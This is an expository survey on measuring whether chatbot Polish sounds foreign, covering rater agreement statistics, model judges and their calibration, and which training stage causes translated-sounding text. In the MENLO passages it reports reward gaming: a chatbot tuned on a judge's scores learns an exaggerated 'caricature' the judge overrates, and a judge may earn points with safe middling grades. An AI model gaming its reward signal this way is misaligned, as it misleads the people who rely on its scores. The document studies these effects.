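The order of the replies can also affect ratings more than the difference being measured. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, raters chose the reply labelled A in 58 to 64 per cent of judgements, leaving out ties, on every criterion except safety. The better models may have appeared as A more often, or the raters may have favoured the reply they read first. An order effect of that size could easily hide a 55 per cent preference or produce a false one, so each reply has to appear equally often in both positions.

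Raters in the same study took 12 minutes per pair on average, including written reasons for five criteria, and earned about $25 an hour, or $5 per pair. At that rate, having three raters judge each of 780 pairs would cost about $11,700 for one of the four comparisons, before paying the writers and translators. A team with less money could collect only enough pairs to detect a 60 per cent preference and accept that it may miss smaller ones. It should also choose its main comparison in advance, because four independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one difference even if none exist.

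### Calculating agreement

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Suppose two raters decide whether each of ten replies sounds foreign. Both say yes to three and no to five, and they disagree about two. Observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. Together they gave 20 answers, 8 yes and 12 no. The chance that two of these answers drawn at random would differ is 2 × (8/20) × (12/19), or 0.505. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.505, which is 0.60.

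Alpha depends heavily on how common the fault is. If the two raters both said no to eight of the ten replies and disagreed about the other two, they would agree 80 per cent of the time. But with only 2 yes answers out of 20, expected disagreement would fall to 0.19 and alpha would be −0.06, slightly worse than chance. The raters would agree that most replies sound fine, but not on which ones sound foreign. A study of rare faults should therefore report the raw counts next to alpha.

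For scores from 1 to 5, alpha usually squares the difference between two ratings, so a 1 and a 5 count as sixteen times the disagreement of a 4 and a 5. Across the whole MENLO dataset, a fifth of rating pairs were two or more points apart, so the average squared difference was at least 0.2 × 2², or 0.8. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.20, which gives an expected squared difference of 2 × 1.20², or 2.88. By this calculation, alpha could be no higher than 1 − 0.8/2.88, or 0.72, which is below the 0.84 that MENLO reports.

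The 0.84 may come from a different version of alpha, or the individual ratings may have varied more than the published standard deviation suggests. Whitehouse and colleagues do not say which formula they used, so a Polish team that got 0.70 could not conclude that its raters were less consistent than MENLO's.

Even a high alpha doesn't mean that raters agree on which reply is better. When GPT-4.1 graded the MENLO replies one at a time, its alpha with the human ratings was also 0.84, but its grades gave the right result (a win for either reply or a tie) in only 42 per cent of pairs. Alpha can be high because raters agree on which replies are very good and which are very bad, whereas the two replies in a pair may be only a point apart. A study that compares replies should calculate agreement on the comparisons.

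### Where native speakers go wrong

Careful, consistent raters can still give misleading results, sometimes because they see too little text. The annotators for Valentini and colleagues, for example, had only single sentences to judge. Raters need to see the user's message and the whole reply, especially to judge forms of address.

Raters may also have stopped noticing English influence. Someone who works in an international company in Warsaw may see stock email phrases translated from English every day, and people who often use chatbots may get used to their phrasing. The tester can check for this by comparing raters who read a lot of English or chatbot text with those who read little. The tester can also look up disputed phrases in the National Corpus of Polish, a large collection of texts from before chatbots.

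The opposite error is purism, where raters mark what they learned to avoid at school instead of what sounds foreign. For example, many Poles say *dokładnie* ("exactly") to agree with someone, but some language guides reject this as a copy of English. The raters' marks on the native writers' replies show how common this error is. If raters mark something as foreign in 15 per cent of those replies and 40 per cent of the model's, only the difference of 25 points counts as evidence against the model. A rater who marks half of the native replies may be a purist, or may have noticed that Polish writers use English patterns too. Reading the marked words usually shows which explanation is right.

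Raters' age and region also matter. Most Poles say they are going *na dwór* (outside), but people in and around Kraków say *na pole*, which elsewhere means "into the field". A rater from Gdańsk might mark the Kraków phrase as a mistake. Older raters may object to a shop's chatbot using *ty*, while younger ones may expect it. *JuICE* drew its raters mainly from universities and warns that its results may reflect what younger and better-educated people notice.

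Averages can hide such differences. If five younger raters give a reply with *ty* a 5 and five older ones give it a 1, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had given it a 3. Whitehouse and colleagues combined ratings by majority vote or averaging, and *JuICE* kept an error only if every rater who checked it agreed. These methods work well for spelling mistakes, but for forms of address the disagreement may be the most useful result, because a developer can learn from it that the right choice depends on the user.

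More general differences between raters can also distort an average. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that people who evaluate translations differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. Comparing the scores one rater gives to two replies cancels out leniency but not the other differences. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of multilingual models should learn from machine translation research, which developed standards for transparent reporting over decades. For a Polish study, this would mean publishing the prompts, all four replies and every rating with the rater's age group and region, so that others can check whether an average of 3 hides a split between raters.

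## Using models as judges in place of native speakers

Having three native speakers judge 780 pairs of replies would cost about $11,700 at the rates described above, and a company that serves 20 languages would have to pay this for each one. A model judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, can do the same work in minutes for a small fraction of the price. It also avoids the work of recruiting annotators. Whitehouse and colleagues had to screen more than 1,000 annotators to cover the 47 language varieties in MENLO.

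A model used as a judge may share the biases of the chatbot it grades, because both learned from much the same data. If both learned from English examples that a good reply begins by praising the question, the judge may score a Polish reply higher for opening with *Świetne pytanie!* ("Great question!"). A second judge with similar training may do the same, so agreement between judges doesn't show that Polish readers would agree with them.

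Researchers often don't check model judges against human ratings in the language being judged. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work or in languages with little data. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One paper presented a dialogue judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English, where its reliability was least in doubt.

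### Do judges favour translated text?

There is direct evidence that a judge can share the fault it is supposed to find. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between a human text and a version that a program had translated into another language and back. They used 200 pairs in each of 30 languages and showed each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Their measure is

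bias = pairs where the judge chose the machine version both times ÷ pairs where it chose the same version both times

If a judge chooses consistently in 150 pairs and picks the machine version in 90 of them, the bias is 60 per cent. The bias was small in languages with the most data and much larger in those with the least. It may be modest in Polish, which has far more text than the lowest-resource languages, but only a test in Polish could confirm this.

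The texts came from Belebele, a reading test whose non-English passages are human translations from English. GPT-4o was therefore choosing between two kinds of translation, and its bias against text a native speaker wrote from scratch could be larger or smaller than the bias measured here. Zhang and colleagues also found that the preferred versions tended to be closer to English in a model's internal representations and easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, but we would expect them if the judge mistakes closeness to English for quality.

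This test can be run in Polish with the four replies per prompt from the evaluation with native speakers. The judge compares the native writer's reply with the one translated from English, in both orders. If Polish readers pick the translated reply as more foreign in 80 per cent of pairs and the judge picks it in 50 per cent, the judge can't be used to measure naturalness.

### Grading replies in pairs

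How the tester asks for a grade makes a large difference. Whitehouse and colleagues gave eight models the chatbot replies that native speakers had rated from 1 to 5. They then worked out from the models' grades which reply in each pair had won, or whether it was a tie, and compared the result with the human ratings. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time. GPT-4.1 did as follows:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Correct outcomes |
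|---|---|
| One reply, no rubric | 38.7% |
| One reply and a rubric | 41.7% |
| One reply, a rubric and three graded examples | 44.0% |
| Two replies, no rubric | 57.0% |
| Two replies and a rubric | 59.2% |

Seeing both replies together raised every model's accuracy by at least 10 points. Rubrics added 2.5 points on average when models graded one reply at a time, and about one point when they graded two. Seeing both probably helps because a judge that grades decent replies one at a time often gives each a 4, missing a difference that is clear when they are side by side.

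Even when given both replies and a rubric, GPT-4.1 misjudged four pairs out of ten. It was most accurate on general tone (69.1 per cent) and least accurate on local facts (37.8 per cent), where it was hardly better than chance.

### Training a judge on human ratings

Whitehouse and colleagues then trained two smaller models as judges by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and those that earn more points become more likely. Each judge earned one point for every grade that matched the human one, half a point for a grade that was one step off, and another point for ranking the two replies as people did. If people gave the replies 4 and 2 and the judge gave them 4 and 3, it earned 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points.

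This raised the share of correct outcomes from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and from 57.1 to 60.0 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Without the point for the right outcome, Qwen's accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent, perhaps because a judge can collect half points by giving safe, middling grades. The best trained judges agreed with the human ratings about as well as people agree with each other, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but they still got nearly four in ten pairs wrong.

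Training the judge only on English ratings did not work. The table shows Qwen3-4B's correct outcomes across all 47 varieties, in per cent:

| Quality judged | No training | English ratings | Ratings in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 66.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Localized tone | 60.5 | 57.4 | 67.6 |
| Fluency | 55.9 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| Localized factuality | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.9 |
| Overall | 57.1 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

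Training the judge on English ratings made it slightly better at judging general tone, which includes being helpful and engaging, but worse at judging localized tone, which includes formality and local expressions. Training on ratings in all languages made it much better at judging localized tone. These results are consistent with the judge's sense of what is helpful, but not of what sounds local, carrying over from English. But only four of the 47 language varieties are English, so the English-trained judge also had far fewer examples. Training a judge on an equally small set of ratings in mixed languages would show how much of the difference came from having fewer examples.

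The test set has only about 38 Polish pairs, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Qwen3-4B got 20 right without training, 22 after English training and 21 after training in all languages.

### An improvement that people found much smaller

A judge can also supply the scores for training a chatbot, and then its mistakes become lessons. Whitehouse and colleagues used their trained Qwen3-4B judge to improve the replies of an ordinary Qwen3-4B. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, the judge graded them in pairs, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. A different judge, the trained Llama 4 Scout, and human raters then compared replies from before and after. They did so in ten languages and varieties, none of them Slavic:

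| Grader | Average before | Average after | Gain | New reply better | Old reply better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 0.86 | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| Human raters | 3.31 | 3.67 | 0.36 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The replies improved, but the gain measured by the judge was more than twice the gain measured by people. People preferred the old reply in over a third of pairs, but the judge preferred it in only a tenth, so it missed most of the cases in which the new reply was worse.

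The researchers guess that judges tend to favour a "stylistic caricature" of native quality, in which the features that make writing sound native are exaggerated. In Polish, this might be a reply to the question about cold radiators that opens with a proverb, adds two colloquial expressions and addresses the head of the cooperative as *Szanowny Panie Prezesie* in every paragraph. A judge that has learned to reward local expressions may raise the score with each one, whereas a Pole would soon find the letter ridiculous.

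The gain has other possible explanations. Training a chatbot on a judge's scores encourages whatever that judge overrates, and the second judge was trained on the same human ratings, so it may overrate the same things. This can't fully explain the gain, because the scores from GPT-4.1, which was not trained on those ratings, showed an even larger gain of 1.16 points across all 47 varieties. Judges may also give longer replies higher scores. The researchers had to change a setting to stop replies from growing excessively long during training.

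Checking a judge only once, before training, can miss a bias that appears afterwards. Before training, the judge gave the replies an average score of 3.36 and people gave them 3.31, so the judge would have seemed almost perfectly calibrated. After training guided by a similar judge, it scored the new replies 0.55 points higher than people did.

### Agreement with Polish raters

The best published figures for Polish are in *PLLuM*. Its developers used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, because data protection rules kept them from sending the material to outside services. The judge compared each reply with a model answer, and the developers adjusted its instructions until they worked well on human-rated examples. Its agreement with human raters was:

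| Quality | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Wrongly refusing a harmless request | 100.0% |
| Wrongly answering a harmful request | 98.4% |
| Proactivity (warning of harm and offering alternatives) | 84.8% |
| Linguistic correctness | 83.0% |
| Factuality | 77.6% |
| Conciseness | 63.2% |

These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they make the judge look more reliable than it is where one answer is very common. By the judge's own count, the models wrongly refused at most 4 per cent of harmless requests, so a judge that never reported a wrongful refusal would also have scored close to 100 per cent.

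The judge agreed with people on linguistic correctness for 83 per cent of replies, but most of the disagreements may be replies that it passed and people rejected. When it graded six models, it passed 93 to 98 per cent of their replies on language. If it also passed 95 per cent in the comparison with people, its failing grades could explain at most 5 points of the 17 per cent disagreement. People must then have objected to at least 12 per cent of all replies after the judge had passed them. The paper doesn't give the counts needed to check this.

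The developers say that judges struggle to assess cultural grounding, subtle safety violations, language correctness and deep factual accuracy reliably. Three of these four are central to whether English training carries over to Polish. In separate tests on emails and formal applications, the developers also found that judges gave significantly higher scores when they graded all criteria at once than when they graded each separately, so it is safer to have a judge grade one criterion at a time.

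Newer judges do better on at least one related task. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations with those of native speakers. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was above 0.86 in French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 in Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Ukrainian is the closest of these to Polish. But a judge can check a translation against its source text, which a Polish answer to a Polish question doesn't have. No published study seems to compare a current judge with Polish readers on whether chatbot replies sound foreign.

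Some testers translate the replies into English before a model judges them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that this gave similar results to judging the originals in high- and mid-resource languages, although average scores shifted somewhat. Translation may be good enough for judging opinions or facts. It is useless for judging naturalness and forms of address, because the informal *Chętnie Ci pomogę* and the formal *Chętnie Panu pomogę* both become "I'll gladly help you".

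### The same answer in different languages

A judge that grades Polish more harshly or more leniently than English will create a gap between the languages or hide one. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges are consistent across languages, using questions and correct answers with the same content in each language. Five judges marked them in 25 languages, including Czech, Russian and Ukrainian but not Polish. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as alpha. They report an average of about 0.3, though the figures in their results table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

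The low kappa values exaggerate the problem, because every answer was correct and kappa, like alpha, can be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7 per cent of the answers to one set of questions, so its verdicts in any two languages must usually have matched, but its kappa was 0.14. This doesn't explain every low value. Llama 3.3 accepted only 53.6 per cent of correct translations, with a kappa of 0.15, so its verdict on a good translation depended heavily on the language.

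Larger judges and judges with special multilingual training were not reliably more consistent. Asking for a short explanation with each grade helped. A majority vote of three judges was usually much more consistent than the worst of them, but less consistent than the best on three of the five tasks. These models are old, but *When Languages Disagree* (2026) still found kappas between 0.20 and 0.41 on five of six datasets. It also points out that a judge can be consistent and wrong. This could happen with a judge that overlooks English phrasing in every language.

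Results are better when the judge only has to pick the better of two answers. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots used as judges and models that score answers during preference tuning, using about 2,900 pairs of answers translated from English into 23 languages. Compared with English, the chatbots lost about 3 points on average, while the scoring models lost more than 8. In Polish, GPT-4 Turbo picked the preferred answer 83.3 per cent of the time, close to its 23-language average of 83.5.

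This is good evidence that the ability to judge content carries over into Polish, but it isn't evidence about judging Polish style. Google Translate produced both answers in every pair, and the "better" one is the one people preferred in English, so a judge could score 100 per cent without being able to tell native Polish from a translation.

### A small Polish classifier for safety labels

A general-purpose judge may not be the best tool for labelling text as safe or unsafe. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 Polish questions and answers, mostly answers written by language models. A safety classifier called Llama Guard produced initial labels, which three annotators reviewed and corrected. All three labelled the first 100 items, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.92. The 900-item test set has 200 safe items and 50 for each of 14 kinds of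 harm. A second version of the test set contains typing errors, missing Polish accents and similar noise.

The researchers trained several classifiers on the remaining items, with or without translated English data. The scores below are macro F1, which averages how well a classifier does on safe and on unsafe text, so that it can't score well by giving everything the same label:

| Classifier | Clean text | Altered text |
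|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with definitions of each harm | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Llama Guard, original | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard, trained on all the data | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| HerBERT, trained on all the data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| HerBERT, trained only on PL-Guard | 0.927 | 0.913 |

HerBERT, a small model trained on Polish text, performed best overall. The retrained Llama Guard was slightly better on clean text, but HerBERT was clearly better on altered text and at identifying the type of harm. Its advantage on altered text is useful in practice because real users make typos and often leave out accents.

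HerBERT trained only on PL-Guard coped best with errors, but it did worse on a different test set, translated from English, scoring 0.678 compared with 0.828 after training on all the data. The annotators started from Llama Guard's suggested labels, which may have influenced them in doubtful cases. HerBERT doesn't recognise refusals, so a tester needs another method to measure over-refusal.

### Calibrating a judge on human ratings

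A tester can still use an imperfect judge after measuring its errors on a sample that native speakers have rated:

1. Draw replies at random from the ones to be graded, with enough from each model and each type of prompt.
2. Have native speakers rate them without seeing the judge's grades, using the same questions.
3. Use one part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions, and keep the rest for measuring its errors. Measuring on the part used for tuning would make the judge look better than it is.
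4. Have the judge grade the whole collection, one question at a time. If it compares pairs, show each pair in both orders.
5. Correct the judge's result by its average error on the part kept back.

For a yes-or-no question, the correction is

corrected share = judge's share in all replies + (people's share − judge's share) in the rated sample

Suppose a judge marks 14 per cent of 2,000 Polish replies as foreign-sounding, and native speakers rate 200 of them (all numbers invented):

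| | Judge: foreign | Judge: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: foreign | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| People: fine | 6 | 134 | 140 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

People marked 30 per cent of the sample as sounding foreign, and the judge marked 12 per cent. Adding the 18-point difference to the judge's own figure of 14 per cent gives a corrected share of 32 per cent, more than double the judge's figure. The judge and the raters agreed on 152 of the 200 replies (76 per cent), but the judge missed 42 of the 60 that sounded foreign to Poles.

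The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate of 32 per cent still has a margin of error of about 6 points. The human ratings alone gave 30 per cent with the same margin, so this judge's 2,000 grades added practically nothing. If the judge and the raters had disagreed about only 16 replies, 13 of them missed by the judge, the margin would have been about 4 points, which would take roughly 500 ratings to reach with people alone. A judge therefore saves money only if it makes few errors on the question at hand.

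The same correction works for average scores, but it has to be measured separately for every model and language. In the MENLO experiment, the judge scored the old replies 0.05 points too high. Subtracting 0.05 from its score for the new replies gives 4.17, still far above the 3.67 that people gave.

### When a judge's score is not enough

Some decisions need human ratings however well the judge has done before:

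- Nobody has compared the judge with native speakers on this quality in this language. Good agreement on refusals in Polish, or on style in English, doesn't count.
- The judge fails to favour native replies over translated ones about as often as Polish readers do.
- The chatbot learned from this judge's scores, or from those of a judge with similar training.
- The judge and the chatbot come from the same family of models, since judges tend to overrate text from the same model.
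- The difference between two chatbots is smaller than the margin of error after correction.
- Native speakers disagree among themselves, for instance about *ty* in a shop's chatbot. A single grade would hide the split.
- A mistake could hurt someone, as with the widower who received an American crisis number.

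## Finding which stage of training is at fault and correcting it

Native raters can tell that a chatbot's Polish sounds foreign, but not why. Suppose a chatbot keeps opening letters with a wish for the reader's good health, translated from English. The model may have read the phrase in translated web pages or imitated it from translated example answers. It may have learned in preference tuning that people like answers containing the English original. Or it may form its answers in something close to English before producing the Polish. The right repair depends on the cause, and replacing some example answers is far less work than repeating pretraining.

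| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Translated text in pretraining | The model favours the phrase before any alignment training, but less so if its Polish text contained few translations |
| Translated example answers | The fault appears or grows when the model learns from example answers |
| Preferences gathered in English | The fault grows during preference tuning, and the model's English answers show the same habit |
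| Internal processing close to English | The fault is there before alignment training even if all the Polish text was native, and is weaker in models trained on more languages |

### Comparing a model before and after alignment

Developers can narrow down the cause by saving a copy of the model after each stage and running the same test on every copy. The copy from before alignment training, called the base model, doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers can instead give each copy the opening of a letter to continue, or compare the probabilities it assigns to a translated phrasing and a native one.

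Kunz and colleagues ran their Swedish sentence pairs on eight models in both base and tuned versions. These are the shares of pairs in which three of the models favoured the native phrasing, in per cent:

| Model | Subtitles, base | Subtitles, tuned | Book, base | Book, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with extra Scandinavian training | 56.7 | 52.8 | 81.3 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 59.9 |
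| EuroLLM 9B | 49.7 | 51.0 | 61.3 | 65.4 |

After tuning, six of the eight models did better on the subtitles, but six did worse on the book pairs where annotators clearly preferred the native phrasing. The book pairs are the better test of naturalness because many of the subtitle translations contain plain errors, which tuned models may have become better at rejecting. Tuning therefore seems to have made most of these models less idiomatic. The comparison can't separate the effect of training on example answers from that of preference tuning, since "tuned" can cover both.

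A base model may not be a clean starting point either. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, because recent base models may have learned from text that other chatbots wrote. The same study excluded Llama 3.1 405B from its Czech comparison because neither version wrote usable Czech. For Polish, the PLLuM family is a better choice. *PLLuM* reports that the project released both base and tuned models and assembled a Polish pretraining corpus of 140 billion tokens.

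### What translated pretraining text can do

If the fault is already present in the base model, translated web pages are an obvious suspect. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, tested what such text does by training small models from scratch on English. One model learned from native English web pages, and the others from English that a language model had translated from one of 24 languages. Each model in this table learned from a gigabyte of text:

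| Training text | Perplexity on native web text | Perplexity on Wikinews | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 15.25 | 11.75 | 75.44% |
| Translated from Swedish | 20.96 | 14.21 | 74.37% |
| Translated from Czech | 22.26 | 13.71 | 73.33% |
| Translated from Ukrainian | 25.95 | 15.22 | 71.48% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model has to choose between at each step, so a lower figure means the model predicts native text better. No model trained on translations matched the model trained on native text on any of the native texts. The Czech-trained model scored only two points lower on grammar, but its perplexity on web text was nearly 50% higher. Training on translations can therefore produce a model that has nearly normal grammar but is worse at predicting what native writers would say.

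The web figures exaggerate the difference because the native model's training text came from the same collection as the test, and the gap on Wikinews is smaller. Real models learn from a mixture of native and translated pages, whereas the models trained on translations here saw no native text. The experiment shows that translated pretraining text is enough to cause a fault of this kind, but not how much it contributes to such faults in a commercial chatbot's Polish.

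Valentini and colleagues do not settle whether their German and Spanish results come from translated training text or from processing that stays close to English. They suggest testing models whose pretraining data is documented. If a model trained on very few translations still used *auch* too rarely in German, translated web pages could hardly be the reason.

### Whether models compose in English

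The idea that models work in English internally became prominent in 2024, when Wendler and colleagues examined Llama 2. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes their finding as a detour through English in the model's middle layers. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar interpret the same work as evidence for concepts that belong to no particular language. They then studied whole sentences rather than the single words Wendler and colleagues had used.

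A language model passes text through dozens of layers and converts the result into probabilities for the next word after the last one. Schut and colleagues applied that conversion after each layer to see which word the model would have produced at that point, a technique called the logit lens. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. For small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*, English equivalents mostly did not appear first.

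Schut and colleagues counted how often this happened in 720 generated sentences per model. In Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya 23. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages and Gemma's essentially on one, which fits the prediction that broader training weakens the effect. (Mandarin is the cleanest case. In Dutch, "water" is spelled as in English, so the lens can't tell which language the model has reached.)

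The logit lens may be part of the reason so much English appears. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) reports that three methods of reading the same internal states of one model, including the logit lens, gave three different mixtures of languages. The logit lens has to express every state as a word from the model's vocabulary, so an idea that belongs to no language may come out as English because English words are the nearest available.

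A second experiment by Schut and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the internal states instead of reading them. To push a model towards a topic, they computed

*v* = *h*(sentences about the topic) − *h*(other sentences)

where *h* is the model's internal state, and added a multiple of *v* while the model was writing. If the states belonged to no language, a *v* computed from French sentences should steer French text as well as one computed from English. In general, the English version worked best, even for text in other languages. This is stronger evidence that English has a special role, though the model may also just represent topics more sharply in the language it knows best.

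None of this shows that the detour through English makes a model's text sound foreign. The detour mainly affects nouns and verbs, while the models that Valentini and colleagues tested avoided odd words but used common ones like *auch* at the wrong frequency. A sentence planned in English might lack *auch*, but nobody has traced a particular unnatural phrase to a particular internal English state. Schut and colleagues also did not test any Slavic languages. If internal English turns out to be the cause, the likely remedy is more Polish in pretraining, since better example answers would not remove the detour.

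### Example answers translated from English

The evidence against translated example answers is more direct. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) repeatedly tested small models as they learned Swedish to see which of two sentences they assigned a higher probability to. Some pairs contrasted a real idiom with a plausible imitation, such as the Swedish comparison of "apples and pears" with the English "apples and oranges". Others contrasted translated Swedish with native phrasing, such as *Låt oss ta en titt* ("Let us take a look") with the more natural *Kom så kollar vi*.

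The models learned grammar and word choice early and idiom slowly. After further training on machine-translated instructions and answers, they quickly lost much of their preference for idiomatic Swedish. Their grammar declined only slightly, so a grammar test would have missed most of the damage.

English pretraining, by contrast, helped. Models pretrained on English before learning Swedish kept improving at idiom, while one trained on Swedish from scratch stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. English habits in a Polish chatbot therefore don't show that the model should have learned less English.

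Leaving out translated answers altogether can preserve a model's fluency, as Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, found in Norwegian. They started with a model that had read a large amount of Norwegian and trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, so that it learned to answer questions. They then made two versions from the same set of about everyday requests and answers, translated from English:

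- One version imitated the translated answers.
- The other saw only the translated requests. It wrote eight answers of its own to each, a model judge scored them, and training made the better ones more likely.

Five native speakers judged the second version more fluent than the first in 67.5 per cent of comparisons. Mistral Nemo, the judge model, was not especially fluent in Norwegian itself and graded answers using an English reference answer. English guidance about what makes an answer good therefore didn't stop the model from writing more fluent Norwegian, because the model never had to imitate foreign-sounding text.

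The two versions differ in training method as well as exposure to translations, so a third version trained to imitate answers written by Norwegians would help separate the two effects. Samuel and colleagues report that even small amounts of translated answers did harm. But their raters judged only fluency, and a fluent answer can still flatter the user. A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn exaggerated habits, as may have happened with the one trained on scores from MENLO's judge.

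### How training made translations too literal

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of translation, is the fullest attempt to trace unnatural text to a training stage. Three professional translators marked every unnaturally literal passage in translations by several models. On average, such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 45.0 per cent of English–Chinese documents and 51.1 per cent of German–English ones.

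When GPT-4 revised its own translations, the share of documents with this problem fell from 43 to 25 per cent. Asking for a natural style in the original request didn't reliably help, and in one comparison made the results slightly worse. Li and colleagues concluded that pretraining had taught the models natural phrasing, but that later training had taught them to treat "translate" as an instruction to follow the source closely.

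They then looked at the later training data. In a sample of 500 example translations for each language pair, 40.4 per cent of the English–Chinese ones and 34.2 per cent of the German–English ones were unnatural in more than a fifth of their text. To test whether these examples caused the fault, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of the same data. The translators ranked the resulting models from 1 (most natural) to 3:

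| Example translations used in training | Average rank, English–Chinese | Average rank, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The second row shows that the improvement didn't come simply from using text by a stronger model. Training on GPT-4's fresh translations made little difference to the models' Chinese, but training on its revisions made a large difference. An automatic measure of translation quality also rose slightly, so the revisions don't seem to have made the models less accurate.

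Filtering out bad examples also worked. Li and colleagues used a base model to find the examples with the highest perplexity and discarded them. Removing 20 per cent improved both naturalness and quality. Naturalness kept improving up to 40 per cent, but removing too many examples harmed both naturalness and quality.

These filtering results are weaker than they look because the study used perplexity both to choose the examples and to measure the improvement. Selecting for low perplexity can also favor bland, conventional text, which is a common mark of translation. For Czech, the closest language to Polish in the study, polishing the examples lowered the perplexity of translations from English from 59.9 to 50.9, but no Czech readers checked the translations.

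A chatbot answering a Polish question has no English sentence to translate, so its wording is less likely to be literal. Kunz and colleagues found that models favoured translated phrasing in Swedish more often when the prompt included the English source. The figures of 45 and 51 per cent therefore do not measure how often chat replies sound translated. Li and colleagues also tested only training by imitation of examples, and leave pretraining and reinforcement learning to later work.

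The method probably does apply to chat. A Polish team can have native speakers mark a few hundred example answers, train one model on the originals and another on corrected versions, and compare the two models. Native speakers should check any corrections a model makes. A company that can't retrain its chatbot could try having it revise each reply before sending it, though nobody seems to have tested this in Polish chat.

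### Using preferences to make text more natural

Preference tuning can also correct a fault from an earlier stage. Guo and colleagues took answers written by Chinese speakers and made a worse copy of each by having a model translate it into English and back. They used the original as the chosen answer and the copy as the rejected one. They left out pairs that were too similar to learn from or too different to have the same meaning, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B on the rest with direct preference optimisation.

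They measured the distance from human writing in vocabulary and sentence structure, as in their comparison of Wikipedia summaries. Lower percentages are better, and each range covers training on pairs made by two different models:

| Task and model | Vocabulary, before | Vocabulary, after | Structure, before | Structure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, Llama | 34.89 | 34.56–35.06 | 12.63 | 11.75–12.59 |
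| Essays, Qwen | 41.45 | 40.58–40.60 | 22.66 | 21.46–22.41 |
| Questions, Llama | 28.05 | 28.01–28.04 | 12.19 | 9.44–9.79 |
| Questions, Qwen | 28.09 | 26.92–27.58 | 12.25 | 10.78–11.19 |

Fifteen of the 16 results improved after training, though often by very little. The clearest gains were in the sentence structure of answers to questions. Scores on a Chinese knowledge exam rose slightly, so the models didn't lose knowledge. In one essay, the untuned Llama described the end of a contest with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", a passive that Chinese writers rarely use. The tuned model wrote that the fastest competitor had won.

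It is less clear that the method removes English influence in particular. Guo and colleagues also made rejected answers by paraphrasing, which worked almost as well as translating into English and back. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the model to prefer human text to any machine text. No native readers compared the models before and after, so we don't know whether anyone would notice the difference.

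The method needs native answers, and Guo and colleagues couldn't find enough of them in French. This may be less of a problem for Polish, because the PLLuM instruction corpus contains human-written answers.

*CM-Align* (2025) describes a method called LIDR that builds preference pairs the opposite way. The chosen answer is one the model translated from its own English, and the rejected answer is one it wrote directly in the other language. This makes sense if the English answer is more accurate, but it also rewards any traces of translation. A developer who wants correct and natural Polish could have a native speaker rewrite the translated answer before marking it as chosen.

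### What PLLuM-Align shows about Polish preferences

PLLuM-Align, by Seweryn and colleagues, is the largest test of preference tuning in Polish and involved 70 people. Annotators wrote more than 84,000 prompts, some adapted from English datasets for Polish users. For the rated pairs, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, linguistic correctness, safety, fairness, conciseness, coherence and helpfulness.

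Seweryn and colleagues excluded synthetic data, meaning prompts and preferences produced by models, but open models still generated most of the answers. Annotators judged these answers and wrote their own or corrected versions where none was good enough. An English habit could therefore survive in a chosen answer if all the alternatives had it or the annotator didn't mind it.

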